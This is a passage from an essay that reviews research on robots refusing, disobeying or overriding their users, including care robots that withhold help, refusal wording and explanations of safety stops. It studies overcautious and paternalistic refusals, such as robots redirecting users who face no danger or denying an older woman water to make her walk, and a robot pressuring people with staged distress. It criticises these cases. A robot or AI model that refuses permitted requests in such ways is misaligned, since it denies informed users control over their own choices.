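Robot guide dogs already exist. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes one that follows the usual division of labour: the handler sets the general direction, and the guide deals with the path and its obstacles. Stopping for a car is therefore the guide's job. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models such a pair mathematically, with a follower that sees hazards and a leader who gives instructions. In the model, the leader can rely on the follower to prevent harm even when no safe path exists. On a real street, however, a safe action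 can become dangerous a moment later, and a robot can mistake a shadow for a hole.

The guide dog is a persuasive example because the handler wants to cross safely and doesn't know about the car, so the refusal corrects a factual mistake. The example is a much weaker argument for a robot refusing to fetch a beer for someone who already knows the effects of drinking it. Mirsky and Stone also want an intelligent cane to direct its user elsewhere when the chosen route is blocked, although nobody is in danger. The cane could just tell the user about the blockage, since the user may be meeting a friend at the barrier.

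### Which refusals a user could overrule

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose that a robot should give reasons for every refusal, and that people should have the last word on some of them. Theirs is a position paper without a working system. The robot checks whether a request is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it breaks a legal, ethical or social norm, and finally whether it would interfere with more important work. The reason for the refusal determines whether the user can overrule it. The examples in this table are mostly theirs:

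| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | Make a sandwich when there is no food | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Lead a blind owner into traffic | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings | Endanger workers near a factory robot | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | Drive a robot taxi off-road | In an emergency |
| Unethical | Send phishing emails | Yes |
| Antisocial | Play loud music at night | Yes |
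| Illegal | Make an illegal U-turn | Yes |
| Inefficient | Clean a spill that another robot will clean later | In an emergency |

The robot's explanation should fit the kind of refusal. If the task is infeasible, the robot reports what it tried and what happened. If the task is dangerous, it gives a safety analysis. If the task would violate a norm, it names the norm and explains why the norm exists. To overrule the robot, the user has to show that they have the authority and accept liability for the result. If a norm is at stake, the user and the robot also have to discuss it, and the user must understand that going ahead will violate it.

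Where the table has a "no", the robot should still listen to the user. If it refuses to make a sandwich because the kitchen is empty, a user who keeps bread in the garage should be able to say so. This corrects the reason for the refusal, as the promise to catch the humanoid robot did, and it requires knowledge rather than authority. When a user overrules a refusal, the reason still applies and the user accepts the consequences.

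The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. An authorised user can make a robot break the law at any time, but can't make a cleaning robot mop up a spill out of turn unless there is an emergency. The owner of a cleaning robot should surely be able to change its schedule, and Slavkovik and colleagues rank the cleaning robot's refusal as the most acceptable one for a person to dispute.

### Danger to the user and danger to others

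Slavkovik and colleagues argue that users should be able to overrule a refusal that protects only themselves. The operator of a factory robot should not be able to overrule a refusal that protects nearby workers, because the workers can't consent to a risk the operator takes. But elsewhere in the same paper, they discuss a robot guide dog whose owner says "go" as a driver runs a red light, and conclude that people should have no choice when obeying would lead to direct serious harm to "the user or someone else". This conflicts with their first position, which would let the blind owner order the robot into the road.

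One way to reconcile the two would be to let users accept small risks but not serious ones. A surgeon then couldn't overrule the robot in the kind of case Slavkovik and colleagues use to defend accepted risk, in which a medical robot refuses a dangerous procedure that the surgeon considers necessary. In this example, the surgeon gives the order but the patient bears the danger. If patients count as other people, the surgeon can never overrule the robot, even when the patient has agreed to the operation. The person at risk is the one who needs to consent, even when someone else gives the order.

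It works better to consider what that person knows. The blind owner doesn't know the car is there, so they haven't accepted the danger from it. The robot should stay put and say "A car is coming." Hardly anyone would then insist. If someone did, refusing would also protect the driver, who might get hurt too.

Suppose instead that the user has heard how often the arm spills and how badly hot soup burns, and still wants the soup carried fast over their own lap. They have knowingly accepted a danger to themselves, so according to the table the arm should obey. But an arm with a fixed speed limit above laps, the kind of safety constraint described at the start, would refuse. The designer has to choose between following the table and setting a fixed limit. A fixed limit is easier to check and doesn't depend on the arm recognising whose lap it is, but it prevents some users from taking a risk that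 they understand and that affects nobody else.

### Breaking the law on request

One argument for letting users overrule a robot's refusal to break the law is that machines are tools that extend a person's will. An ordinary car doesn't stop its driver from speeding, and the courts deal with the driver afterwards. Another argument is that laws can't foresee every emergency. In one of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, a robot taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn for a passenger who needs to get to hospital, and the passenger forces it to turn.

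Mirsky suggests that a car might decide for itself to break the speed limit when a passenger has a medical emergency. It seems safer to leave the decision to a person who will be held responsible for it, although this doesn't help a passenger who has lost consciousness.

However, many laws exist to protect other people. If the U-turn might hit a cyclist, the refusal belongs in the row about danger to the surroundings, and the passenger can't overrule it. The passenger can overrule it if the street is empty, because the law is then the only reason for the refusal. The taxi can tell these cases apart only if its sensors have covered the whole street.

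The phishing example is harder to defend. According to the table, someone with the necessary authority could accept liability and make an assistant send fraudulent emails to strangers. Like the factory workers, those strangers have not consented. The sender's liability would not prevent the fraud, and it would help the victims only if they could find the sender and the sender could pay. A better rule would let users overrule a refusal only when any physical or financial harm would fall on people who have accepted it. This rule would still allow a U-turn on an empty road.

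### Accepting risks in care

Disagreements about which risks to accept are most common in care, where the person giving the orders is often the one in danger. A robot that refuses a user for their own good is acting paternalistically. Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*, asked 122 people in the Netherlands, Britain and France what they thought of such refusals. The participants met in 21 discussion groups, each made up of older people, informal carers such as relatives, or professional caregivers.

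Marie is a fictional 78-year-old with leg ulcers that would heal better if she walked more. She finds walking uncomfortable and is afraid of falling, so she has a robot bring her water. The researchers asked whether the robot should refuse to fetch drinks unless she walked to the kitchen with it.

Most of the older people thought that Marie should stay in control, even if she chose badly. One said of older people, "if they say ‘no’ it should be ‘no’". Carers largely agreed, but some professionals could imagine wanting the robot to go against the user's wishes for safety reasons. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, draw on the same series of groups and report that participants preferred to settle conflicts through compromise, persuasion and negotiation, and usually put autonomy ahead of other values, with some exceptions for safety. Draper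 and Sorell had already argued for that ranking in print and coded many of the transcripts themselves, but they had not shown participants the ranking.

The strongest argument on Marie's side is about equality. An able-bodied person who wants a drink can walk to the kitchen without needing anyone's permission. Marie depends on the robot, so its refusal turns her nurse's advice into something close to an order. The nurse and the robot also can't know how much the walk hurts her today.

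However, some choices rule out later ones. If Marie never walks, she may lose the ability to, and with it the chance to live at home. Bedaf and colleagues point out that a robot that always obeys could erode the independence it is meant to support. Her relatives and carers would also bear some of the consequences. These are good reasons for the robot to encourage her to walk, but they don't show that withholding water is acceptable, and several participants worried that she would go thirsty.

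Their worry applies to paternalistic refusals in general, because refusing has risks too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the soup arm scalds a frail user once in 1,000 fast carries and never on slow ones. If it refuses to go fast, the user gets up and fetches the bowl one time in five, and scalds themselves on 1 in 100 of those trips. The refusal then leads to 2 scalds in 1,000 meals instead of 1. To protect the user, the arm has to predict what they will do after it refuses.

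What the user agreed to in advance may also matter. Several of the older participants thought that someone who had accepted a robot on certain terms should cooperate with it, even if it seemed to nag. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a related poll about a 68-year-old alcoholic whose doctor has told her to stop drinking, and a severely obese man who has had a stroke and asks for junk food. Of 325 respondents, more than three quarters said the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. When asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

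Who owns the robot doesn't change what alcohol does to the patient or whose body it damages. Respondents may have taken ownership as a sign of what she had agreed to. If so, it would be better to settle the terms explicitly by having the patient and the doctor program the robot together, as one respondent suggested.

Another respondent wanted the robot to refuse once or twice and then obey. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which a robot did roughly this. People had to tell it to knock down towers of cans, including a red one that it had just built. It protested, began to show distress if they persisted, and gave in after three repeated requests. Between a third and a half of the participants who came back to the red tower stopped before the robot gave in. A hidden operator controlled the robot, and its distress contained no information about the tower. Repeated protests of this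 kind put pressure on the user, whereas refusing once with a reason and then obeying is close to giving advice.

### When the person may not understand the risk

Informal carers in Bedaf and colleagues' study thought it less important to respect a user's decisions if the user had a cognitive impairment. Some professionals made a similar distinction. The researchers recruited only older people without cognitive decline, so the study doesn't include the views of people with such impairments.

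A user can accept a risk only if they understand it. If they have forgotten that hot soup burns, saying "I don't mind" isn't acceptance, and the arm has no good reason to drop its refusal. Someone else has to decide, ideally a person who knows what the user used to want. This should apply only to the decision in question, because a person who can't keep track of their antibiotics may still know that they hate waiting for dinner.

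It is dangerous for the robot to infer from a user's choice alone that they don't understand the risk, because anyone who disagreed with it would then seem confused and nobody could overrule it. The arm could ask what might happen if the soup spilled. A user who answers "I'd burn my legs, but you hardly ever spill" has shown that they understand, whatever they choose. If the answer makes no sense, the arm can explain again and, if the danger is serious, call someone the user has named. A short question is a poor test of mental capacity, so the arm shouldn't use the answer to take over other decisions.

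A public exhibit in Karlsruhe gives some idea of how far people trust a robot to make such judgements. Mital, Gnisa and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention*, put up posters of four dilemmas and invited passers-by to choose what the robot should do and write down the consequences. When a child ran into traffic, many wanted the robot to stop the child at once rather than tell the parents. When two children fought at school, they were more hesitant and suggested watching, giving a warning or fetching an adult. Some rejected any robot decision about which of two hospital patients to treat first. (The fourth dilemma was about an elderly woman struggling to find change at a supermarket checkout.)

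Visitors seem to have cared about both the size of the danger and whether the robot could interpret the situation. A car approaching a crossing is easy to interpret, but it is harder to tell whether Marie understands what she is refusing. The exhibit can't show how common these views are, because it collected 65 notes from an unknown number of people, and visitors used the colour-coded notes too inconsistently for the researchers to count votes. The dilemmas were also about stepping in, and none involved a user giving the robot an order.

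### Refusing with concern or with an alternative

Once a robot has decided to refuse, it can express concern, offer an alternative or do neither. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, present the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, which combines a small survey of people with a large simulation. For the survey, 54 people read ten short scenarios in which someone gave a robot a clearly risky order, such as lifting a crate stacked above its rated capacity. In each scenario, they saw one of three responses and rated it from 1 to 7:

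| Response | Example | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The robot lifts the crate | 2.84 |
| Refuse with concern | "I'm worried this is unsafe" | 6.11 |
| Refuse with an alternative | The robot offers to bring a dolly | 6.20 |

People rated the refusal that offered an alternative as the safest and the refusal that expressed concern as the most empathic. The large gap in trust was between refusing and obeying. The survey didn't include a plain refusal for comparison, so it doesn't show that offering an alternative or expressing concern raised trust. Every order was plainly dangerous, so the survey also doesn't show how people react when a robot refuses a reasonable request. Most participants were aged 18 to 24 and lived in Ukraine.

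The remaining results come from simulated robots dealing with simulated people. Kuzmenko and Shvai trained the robots to choose between complying, four kinds of refusal, asking for clarification and proposing an alternative. On average, the standard robot obeyed and caused harm on 1.7 percent of risky orders. When it could not ask for clarification or propose alternatives, the rate rose to 5.0 percent. Its score for refusing when it should, and only then, fell from 0.81 to 0.46 out of 1.

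Much of this follows from the simulation's assumptions. Each clarifying question halves the noise in the robot's estimate of the risk because the designers set it to. Simulated trust rises by a fixed amount after an explanation, so the finding that explanations sustain trust partly repeats an assumption. The published formula for when a refusal is justified also looks wrong. Kuzmenko and Shvai say that lower trust leads to more refusals, but the formula implies fewer. It compares the risk with a threshold that starts at 0.5 and rises as the user's trust falls. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and the user in the best possible mood, a drop in trust from 1 to 0.4 raises the threshold to 0.8. A robot that refuses above the threshold would then accept an order with a risk of 0.7 that it would have refused before.

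An experiment with a similar title did include a bare refusal. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people fight fires in a computer game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help. It told half of the players "I'm busy", and told the rest that it had to help someone leave the building first. It came back after 30 seconds in both versions. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game:

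| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| With a reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason did little to reduce the immediate drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely, and the difference at the end was significant (p = 0.026). The results of a longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, are less clear. Trust fell by 6.4 points with "I'm busy" and by 5.8 with the reason. These drops are nearly the same size, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the larger one was significant. The message with a reason was also less curt than "I'm busy". Players couldn't see the person the robot was helping, so a robot that made up an emergency would presumably have regained their trust just as well.

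### Matching politeness to the request

A refusal can also imply that the user was wrong to ask. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) tested how strongly a robot should imply this. In their videos, a humanoid robot is teaching two students a board game when one leaves the room. The other asks the robot for a hint about how to win, or asks it to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot replies with a polite question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or with a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Fifty-eight people watched all four combinations of request and reply.

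People found the rebuke much too harsh for the request for a hint, and only this combination clearly made the robot less likeable. For the wallet request, the rebuke seemed about right, and there was weak evidence that the question was not harsh enough. People also rated the question as too polite in that case (67 on a scale where 50 was ideal), but they had found the robot slightly too polite even before it refused anything. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot should match its harshness to the seriousness of the request and err towards mildness if it is unsure.

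A user who wants the soup fast hasn't done anything wrong, so the soup arm has no reason to rebuke them. If it must refuse because of a guest, it could say, "I can't go fast past your guest, because a spill would burn them. I can go fast round the other side of the table." This gives the user the reason and a way to get most of what they wanted. If only the user is at risk, and the designer allows the user to overrule the refusal, the arm should add that the user can tell it to go ahead.

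A polite question can also mislead users about what a robot is willing to do. Robots often respond to an unclear order by asking what the person meant, before checking whether they would carry it out. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) gives the example of a robot that hears "punch the student" and asks whether the person means Alice or Bob, which implies that it would punch one of them. In earlier experiments, people who saw such exchanges thought the robot found the action more acceptable, and came to find it more acceptable themselves.

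In Jackson and Williams's alternative, the robot first simulates every possible meaning of the order and discards those that are forbidden or impossible. If several remain, it asks about those. If one remains, it says what it takes the person to mean and starts on it. If none remain, it explains why. If a soup arm worked this way and a user said "bring the bowl" when only one of two bowls was safe to carry, the arm would start to bring that one without mentioning the other. A user who wanted the other bowl wouldn't learn that the arm had in effect refused to bring it.

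Even well-worded refusals may lose their effect if they are too frequent. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of AI systems that decline to answer questions, suggests that people may take an occasional refusal as a sign of caution but repeated refusals as a sign of incompetence.

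## Keeping the user informed while the robot overrides them

Unlike a refusal, an override happens while the robot is moving, and the user may not be able to tell what caused it. Suppose the soup arm's user pushes the joystick fully forward and the arm slows down. The user may suspect that the joystick is faulty, the battery is low, or the arm has the wrong destination for the soup. The natural response is to push harder, which won't help in any of these cases.

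The arm may have slowed down because a guest leaned towards the bowl and triggered a safety constraint. The user often can't lift such a constraint (the previous section discusses when they may overrule one), but can still wait, ask the guest to move or send the soup another way. Alternatively, the arm may be under shared control and combining the user's commands with movements it has calculated. Its estimate of what the user wants may then be wrong, and the user can correct it only if they know what that estimate is.

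### Explaining a stop from the robot's own record

A robot could explain a stop with a plausible sentence that has little to do with what its controller did. To prevent this, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration*, make the robot answer from the data that its safety controller used. At each moment, the robot keeps a safety state with four parts:

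- the person's position, direction of movement and role
- the robot's own position, speed and load
- the surroundings, including anything that blocks its view
- the safety limits, such as the minimum distance from a person.

The controller checks each action the planner proposes against the limits. If the action would break a limit, the controller substitutes a safer action, such as slowing down or stopping. If several limits apply at once, the controller follows a fixed order of priority. The robot then stores the state, the action and the active limits in a record called a decision trace.

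The robot uses this record to answer three kinds of question. In this example for the soup arm, the numbers are invented, and full speed is 0.6 metres per second:

| Question | How the robot finds the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did you slow down?" | It looks up the limit that caused the change | "Your guest is 30 centimetres from the bowl, so I can't go above 0.25 metres per second" |
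| "Why not go at half speed?" | It checks the other action and finds the limit it would break | "Half speed is 0.3, which is still too fast" |
| "What if my guest moves back?" | It changes that fact in a copy of the state and checks every limit again | "Once they are a metre away, I can go at full speed" |

The what-if check always uses the original limits. The user can ask about a different position for the guest, but not about a limit of 0.4 instead of 0.25, so asking a question cannot make the arm move less safely. The check is also simpler than making a new plan that includes the user's suggestion, because the robot only tests whether an action is allowed in one situation. Xu and colleagues expect the check to need little extra computing, though they report no timings.

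A truthful answer to "why" can still mislead if it names only one of two active limits. Suppose the bowl is also full, and full bowls have their own speed limit. If the arm mentions only the guest, the user may ask the guest to move and then find that the arm is still slow. The arm should therefore run the what-if check, which covers every limit, before it suggests a remedy.

Another gap in the decision trace is that it stores the action the robot took but has no separate entry for the action the user or the planner wanted. To tell the user what it changed, the arm would have to record both the 0.6 metres per second they asked for and the 0.25 they got.

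Answers from such a record match what the controller did, but the controller can be wrong about its surroundings. If the arm mistakes a coat on a chair for a guest, it will say that a guest is close to the bowl. This message is still more useful than "safety stop", because the user can see the coat and move it.

### The robot and the forklift

Xu and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that carries steel beams across a building site. When a forklift drives in front of it, the robot's confidence in what it can see falls to 0.52, below the safe threshold of 0.6. This activates the visibility constraint, and the robot slows down. (In the paper's table of rules, the same constraint makes it pause.) If a worker asks why it slowed down, the robot replies that its confidence has fallen below the safe threshold.

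The robot answers the other two questions in the same way. It can't carry on at normal speed because confidence is 0.52, below the required 0.6. If the worker asks what would happen if the forklift left and confidence rose to 0.7, the robot puts 0.7 into a copy of the state and finds that it could continue, provided nobody was too close. If the worker says they are in a hurry, confidence is still 0.52 and the answer doesn't change.

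In a longer exchange, the worker offers to guide the robot past the forklift. The robot agrees to follow if the worker stays within one metre on its right. This answer lets work resume, but it is hard to derive from the published rules. A guide doesn't obviously raise the visibility figure, so the robot should still pause. The paper also gives 1.5 metres as an example of a minimum distance elsewhere, and a worker within one metre would be closer than that.

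The robot may have separate limits for being guided, which would be reasonable. If so, the conversation has switched it to different limits, and it should tell the worker how they differ, for example by saying, "I'll be closer to you than usual in this mode."

The demonstration is fully scripted, and Xu and colleagues have not tested the method with users, so it isn't known whether workers would understand the answers, act on them correctly or have time to ask. The wording probably matters a lot. A worker can act on "The forklift is blocking my view" more easily than on "my visibility confidence is 0.52". The rules also treat 0.52 as exact, although a robot that can't see well may not be able to measure its visibility precisely.

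### What manufacturers must tell users

European law requires manufacturers to tell users about the risks that remain in a machine, but it covers explanations of particular stops in less detail. The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from the French workplace-safety organisation EUROGIP.

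Under the regulation, manufacturers must first remove hazards or reduce them as far as possible through design, then protect people from the remaining hazards, and finally inform users of the risks that the protection doesn't cover. The old directive sets a similar order. A manufacturer therefore can't leave an avoidable danger in a soup arm and rely on a warning. If hot soup can still burn someone when the arm moves slowly, the instructions have to describe that risk in language suited to users without professional training.

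Several duties in the regulation resemble parts of an override explanation:

| Subject | Duty | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining risks | Give the necessary warnings and describe the risks in the instructions | Users |
| Planned actions | Where relevant, design certain autonomous machines to communicate "what it is going to do and why" | Operators |
| Danger around an autonomous mobile machine | Where the machine has remote supervision, alert the supervisor to situations that need their intervention | Supervisors |
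| Safety decisions by software in certain autonomous machines | Make it possible to record the data and keep them for a year | Authorities, on request |

The duty to communicate planned actions comes closest to a duty to explain an override. But it applies to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which roughly means machines that learn, so it may not cover a fixed-rule robot like the one on the building site. It also concerns plans, so an arm that is going to slow down near the table would have to announce it, but it is less clear whether the duty covers a stop the arm made a second ago because a child ran past.

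The recording duty would produce something like a decision trace, but only so that authorities can check that the machine conforms to the rules. A user who wants to know why the arm stopped can't rely on this record and would need the manufacturer to offer a readable log voluntarily.

After a stop, the regulation normally requires someone to restart the machine deliberately, although a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. Neither the general requirements nor those for mobile machines specifically require telling the user which limit caused a protective stop. They do require the information needed to control a machine to be easy to understand and not to overload the operator. Arguably, a user who doesn't know why the arm has stopped lacks this information.

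A soup arm sold for home use might not have to follow these rules. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the separate European rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. In a 2026 amendment, the European Union instructed the European Commission to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including transparency and human oversight, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

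Personal care robots, which fetch things, assist people physically or carry them, also have an international standard, ISO 13482. The current edition (ISO, 2014) covers safe design, protective measures and "information for use", which in machinery standards generally means manuals, markings and warning signals. It has a chapter on information for use and a clause on restarting normal operation, but no separate chapter on explaining protective stops. BSI, the British standards body, notes in its consumer guide that the standard doesn't cover ethical issues. A second edition for service robots has reached the final-draft stage.

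The limits can be less certain than they sound. According to SFS, Finland's standards association, no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for collisions existed when ISO 13482 appeared, so a designer may have had to use some judgement to set a limit. An arm that says "safety rules require this" should be able to name the rule, and shouldn't use the phrase for a speed chosen only because its manufacturer thought it sensible.

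### When the robot steers as well

In shared control, the robot may override the user a little all the time. A common method, linear blending, takes a weighted average of the two inputs:

u = (1 − α) × u_user + α × u_robot

Here u is the movement that the arm makes, and α is the robot's weight, between 0 and 1. At 0, the user has full control, and at 1 the robot does. Suppose the user pushes right at full speed (+1) and the robot pushes left at full speed (−1). If the robot's weight is 0.8, the result is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, so the arm moves left at 0.6 of full speed. Other weights give different results for the same two inputs:

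| Robot's weight | Movement | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.6 | The arm goes right, but rather slowly |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | The arm barely moves right |
| 0.5 | 0 | The arm stands still |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | The arm goes left |

At a weight of 0.5, the user may well conclude that the arm is broken. At 0.8, letting go of the joystick makes things worse, because the user's input drops to 0 and the arm moves left at 0.8. Someone who expects an arm to stop when they let go would not learn this from the formula.

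Many systems that blend the user's commands with the robot's give the robot's more weight as it becomes more confident about what the user wants. This helps if the robot has guessed correctly, but if it is confident and wrong, the user has the least influence when they most need to correct it. Blending also seems hard to reconcile with a rule in the European Union's machinery regulation that the movement of a control device must be consistent with its effect, because the arm could go left while the user pushes the joystick right.

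### How much control people feel they have

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured how the weight given to a robot's steering affects people's sense of agency. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to an object on a table, while the robot steered in a straight line towards the same object. The researchers varied the robot's weight between 0 and 1 without telling participants what it was. Participants then rated four statements, such as that the arm had moved as if it was obeying their will. Their sense of agency fell on all four as the robot's weight rose.

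This happened even though the robot and the participant always wanted the same object, so people can feel overridden by a robot that has understood their goal. Participants could mostly tell two trials apart if the robot's weight differed by 0.2 or more. At a difference of 0.1, most thought the weights were equal. Users might therefore not notice for some time that a robot was taking over in small steps.

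The arm took shorter paths when the robot had more weight, and across all trials a stronger sense of agency went with a longer path (r = 0.52). Collier and colleagues interpret this as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. But the robot's weight alone could produce the correlation, since raising it both shortened the path and reduced the sense of agency. The correlation doesn't show that users must feel less in control to get a short path. In some trials with a high robot weight, the path was close to the shortest possible and the participant's sense of agency was still above neutral. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which automation increased the sense of agency.

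In a second part of the study, participants could set the robot's weight themselves at any time with a dial that started at 0.5. The average weight was at or near 0.5 in 54 percent of the 192 trials. In 20 percent it was around 1, and in only 5 percent it was 0. In two thirds of trials, participants never changed the weight. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have influenced people, and suggest that the dial was too much to think about while steering. Users of a household arm would probably leave such a dial near the manufacturer's setting too, so providing one doesn't mean they have chosen how much the robot overrides them.

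Unlike a plain blend, their system mixes only the directions and takes the speed from the joystick. In the left-right example, the arm would move left at full speed, and the harder the user pushed right, the faster it would go left. But the arm stops when the user lets go, so they can easily end an override they don't understand.

Collier and colleagues propose that a robot could monitor the angle between the direction the user pushes and the direction the arm moves. When the user pushes right and the robot pushes forward with equal weight, the arm moves diagonally and the angle is 45 degrees. If the robot's weight is 0.8, the angle is 76 degrees. In the left-right example, it is 180 degrees. Larger angles tended to go with a weaker sense of agency.

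A robot arm carrying soup could decide when to speak by measuring the angle between the direction the user pushes and the direction the arm moves. A correction of 5 degrees hardly needs explaining, but a user who pushes right and sees the arm go forward needs an explanation. The arm would also have to compare speeds, because the angle is zero when the arm slows from 0.6 to 0.25 metres per second without changing direction.

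Collier and colleagues warn that people with disabilities may experience agency differently from the participants in their study. They do cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, who were on average more satisfied with manual control than with full automation, even though automation took less effort.

The household survey by Yang and colleagues suggests that it also matters who decides how a robot behaves. Besides ranking the four robots for different chores, participants rated how much agency they would feel with each. The researchers' statistical model predicts these ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

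| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, and it then acts by itself | 2.5 |
| It acts by itself as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A professional steers it remotely | 1.4 |

Although the taught robot acts by itself, people rated their sense of agency one point higher with it than with the robot running the manufacturer's program. Yang and colleagues write that the taught robot "highly preserved" people's sense of agency, but that is too strong because the score was below the middle of the scale. The comparison is also flawed because the survey told participants that they could take over the taught robot with a controller if they disliked what it was doing, but mentioned no such option for the manufacturer's robot. People may have valued the chance to step in as much as the teaching.

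None of the four robots used shared control, so applying this to overrides is a guess. But users might mind an override less if they had set the rule behind it. If the user told the arm during setup to slow down near their lap, the arm can say "You asked me to go slowly here." The user can then withdraw the request. The arm shouldn't say this about a limit the manufacturer set, because the user didn't choose it and may not be able to change it.

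### Showing what the robot thinks the user wants

A user can correct a robot's guess more easily if they can see it. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested this with 25 people who steered a robot arm with a game controller. Except under manual control, the arm blended their input with a movement towards the object it had guessed they wanted. Participants did two tasks under six conditions:

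| Condition | What participants saw or heard |
|---|---|
| Manual control | Nothing, and the robot didn't help |
| Help without a display | Nothing |
| Simple picture | A box around the object the robot had guessed |
| Detailed picture | Boxes around all possible objects, with names and confidence scores |
| Simple speech | The name of the object whenever the guess changed |
| Detailed speech | The name and confidence score of each object that scored above 40 percent |

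After the arm picked up an item, the displays showed or announced the predicted drop-off location. In the simpler task, participants placed bottles and condiments on two shelves. In the harder one, they had to pick three items out of a clutter of six and put them in the right recycling bins in a set order.

In both tasks, all four displays increased the share of time that the robot's guess matched the participant's goal and reduced the number of times the guess changed. No display was significantly better than another on either measure. The guessing software was the same throughout, so participants must have steered differently once they knew the robot's guess.

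Belsare and colleagues treat each change in the robot's guess as a sign that the user corrected it. This measure can't distinguish a user who agrees with the robot from one who has given up and let it take the wrong bottle, because the guess would stay the same either way. Their other measure separates these cases by comparing the guess with the goal the researchers had assigned. Agreement with that goal rose, so the displays seem to have helped people get the robot to do what they wanted, not just led them to stop resisting it.

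The effect on trust is less clear. On a scale from 1 to 7, the simple picture raised average trust by 0.96 in the sorting task (from 4.56 to 5.52) and by 0.88 in the shelving task (from 4.40 to 5.28). Only the first increase was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the two increases are too similar to support Belsare and colleagues' conclusion that the effect depends on the task.

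People's favourite display did change between the tasks:

| Favourite | Shelving (simpler) | Sorting (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed picture | 52% | 16% |
| Simple picture | 24% | 48% |
| Simple speech | 12% | 16% |
| Detailed speech | 0% | 8% |
| Help without a display | 8% | 4% |
| Manual control | 4% | 8% |

One participant liked seeing the confidence scores while shelving, but said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Sorting was harder and involved more objects, so the detailed picture was more crowded when people had less attention to spare. Practice may also have reduced their need for detail while sorting, if everyone did the shelving first. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions within each task, but don't report randomising the order of the tasks.

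Detailed speech did badly in both tasks, and one participant found it too distracting to concentrate. Users can't skip a spoken sentence the way they can ignore a picture until they want to look at it. A few people liked simple speech because it let them keep their eyes on the arm, and it may be the only option for users who can't see a screen. This study had no participants with motor impairments either.

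### A guess about the goal is not a reason

The displays in this study showed what the robot thought the user wanted. That is different from explaining why the robot won't do it. Suppose the user steers the soup towards the table and the arm hardly moves. A box around the table on the screen means something different in each of these situations:

| Why the arm resists | What the box shows | What the user still needs to know |
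|---|---|---|
| It thinks the user wants the side table | The wrong table | How to correct the guess |
| It knows the goal but its planner favours a slower carry | The right table | What the slow carry gains, and how to insist on the fast one |
| It knows the goal but a guest is too close | The right table | Which limit applies, and what would lift it |

The display solves most of the problem in the first situation. In the other two, it could make the arm's behaviour more puzzling, because the user sees that the arm has identified their goal but still isn't helping them reach it. The study couldn't show this, because the arm never had a reason to withhold help once it had guessed the goal.

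Both kinds of override can happen at once. Suppose the user asks for 0.6 metres per second, but the planner's target is 0.4 because the bowl is full. If each has half the weight, the blended speed is 0.5 metres per second. The safety limit near the guest then cuts this to 0.25. The arm now moves 0.35 metres per second slower than the user asked, with 0.1 of the reduction due to the planner and 0.25 due to the safety limit.

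If the arm says only "I've slowed down for your guest", the user will expect full speed once the guest moves, but will get 0.5. The sentence is true, but it mentions only the safety limit and omits the ordinary trade-off behind the other 0.1, which the user might have objected to. To prevent this, the arm has to record the user's input, the blended movement and the final movement separately, and mention each cause that made a noticeable difference.

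### What to put in an override notice

A useful notice tells the user what the arm changed, what caused the change, what they can do about it and when they will have control again. For the soup arm, it might sound like this:

| Part of the notice | A guest is too close | The arm has guessed the wrong table |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | "I've slowed down" | "I'm steering left" |
| Cause | "because your guest is close to the bowl." | "because I think you want the side table." |
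| What the user can do | "You could ask them to lean back." | "Press the button to steer by yourself." |
| When control returns | "I'll follow your speed again once they're a metre away." | "I'll stop steering as soon as you press it." |

Only the first notice involves a limit. In the second, the arm is acting on a guess about what the user wants, and it should say so. "I think you want the side table" invites the user to correct it, while "going to the side table" sounds like a decision.

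The whole notice takes several seconds to say, which is too long if the bowl is about to hit someone. In that case, the arm should act first, give the cause in a few words ("Guest too close") and leave the rest until the movement is safe. If the arm can foresee the override, it should give the notice beforehand. On later trips, the first two parts are probably enough for a user who has heard the rest.

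If the what-if check shows that nothing the user could do would help, the arm should say so. It doesn't need to add "for your safety", because those words don't help the user decide what to do, and they make it harder for the user to object if the arm has mistaken a coat for a guest.

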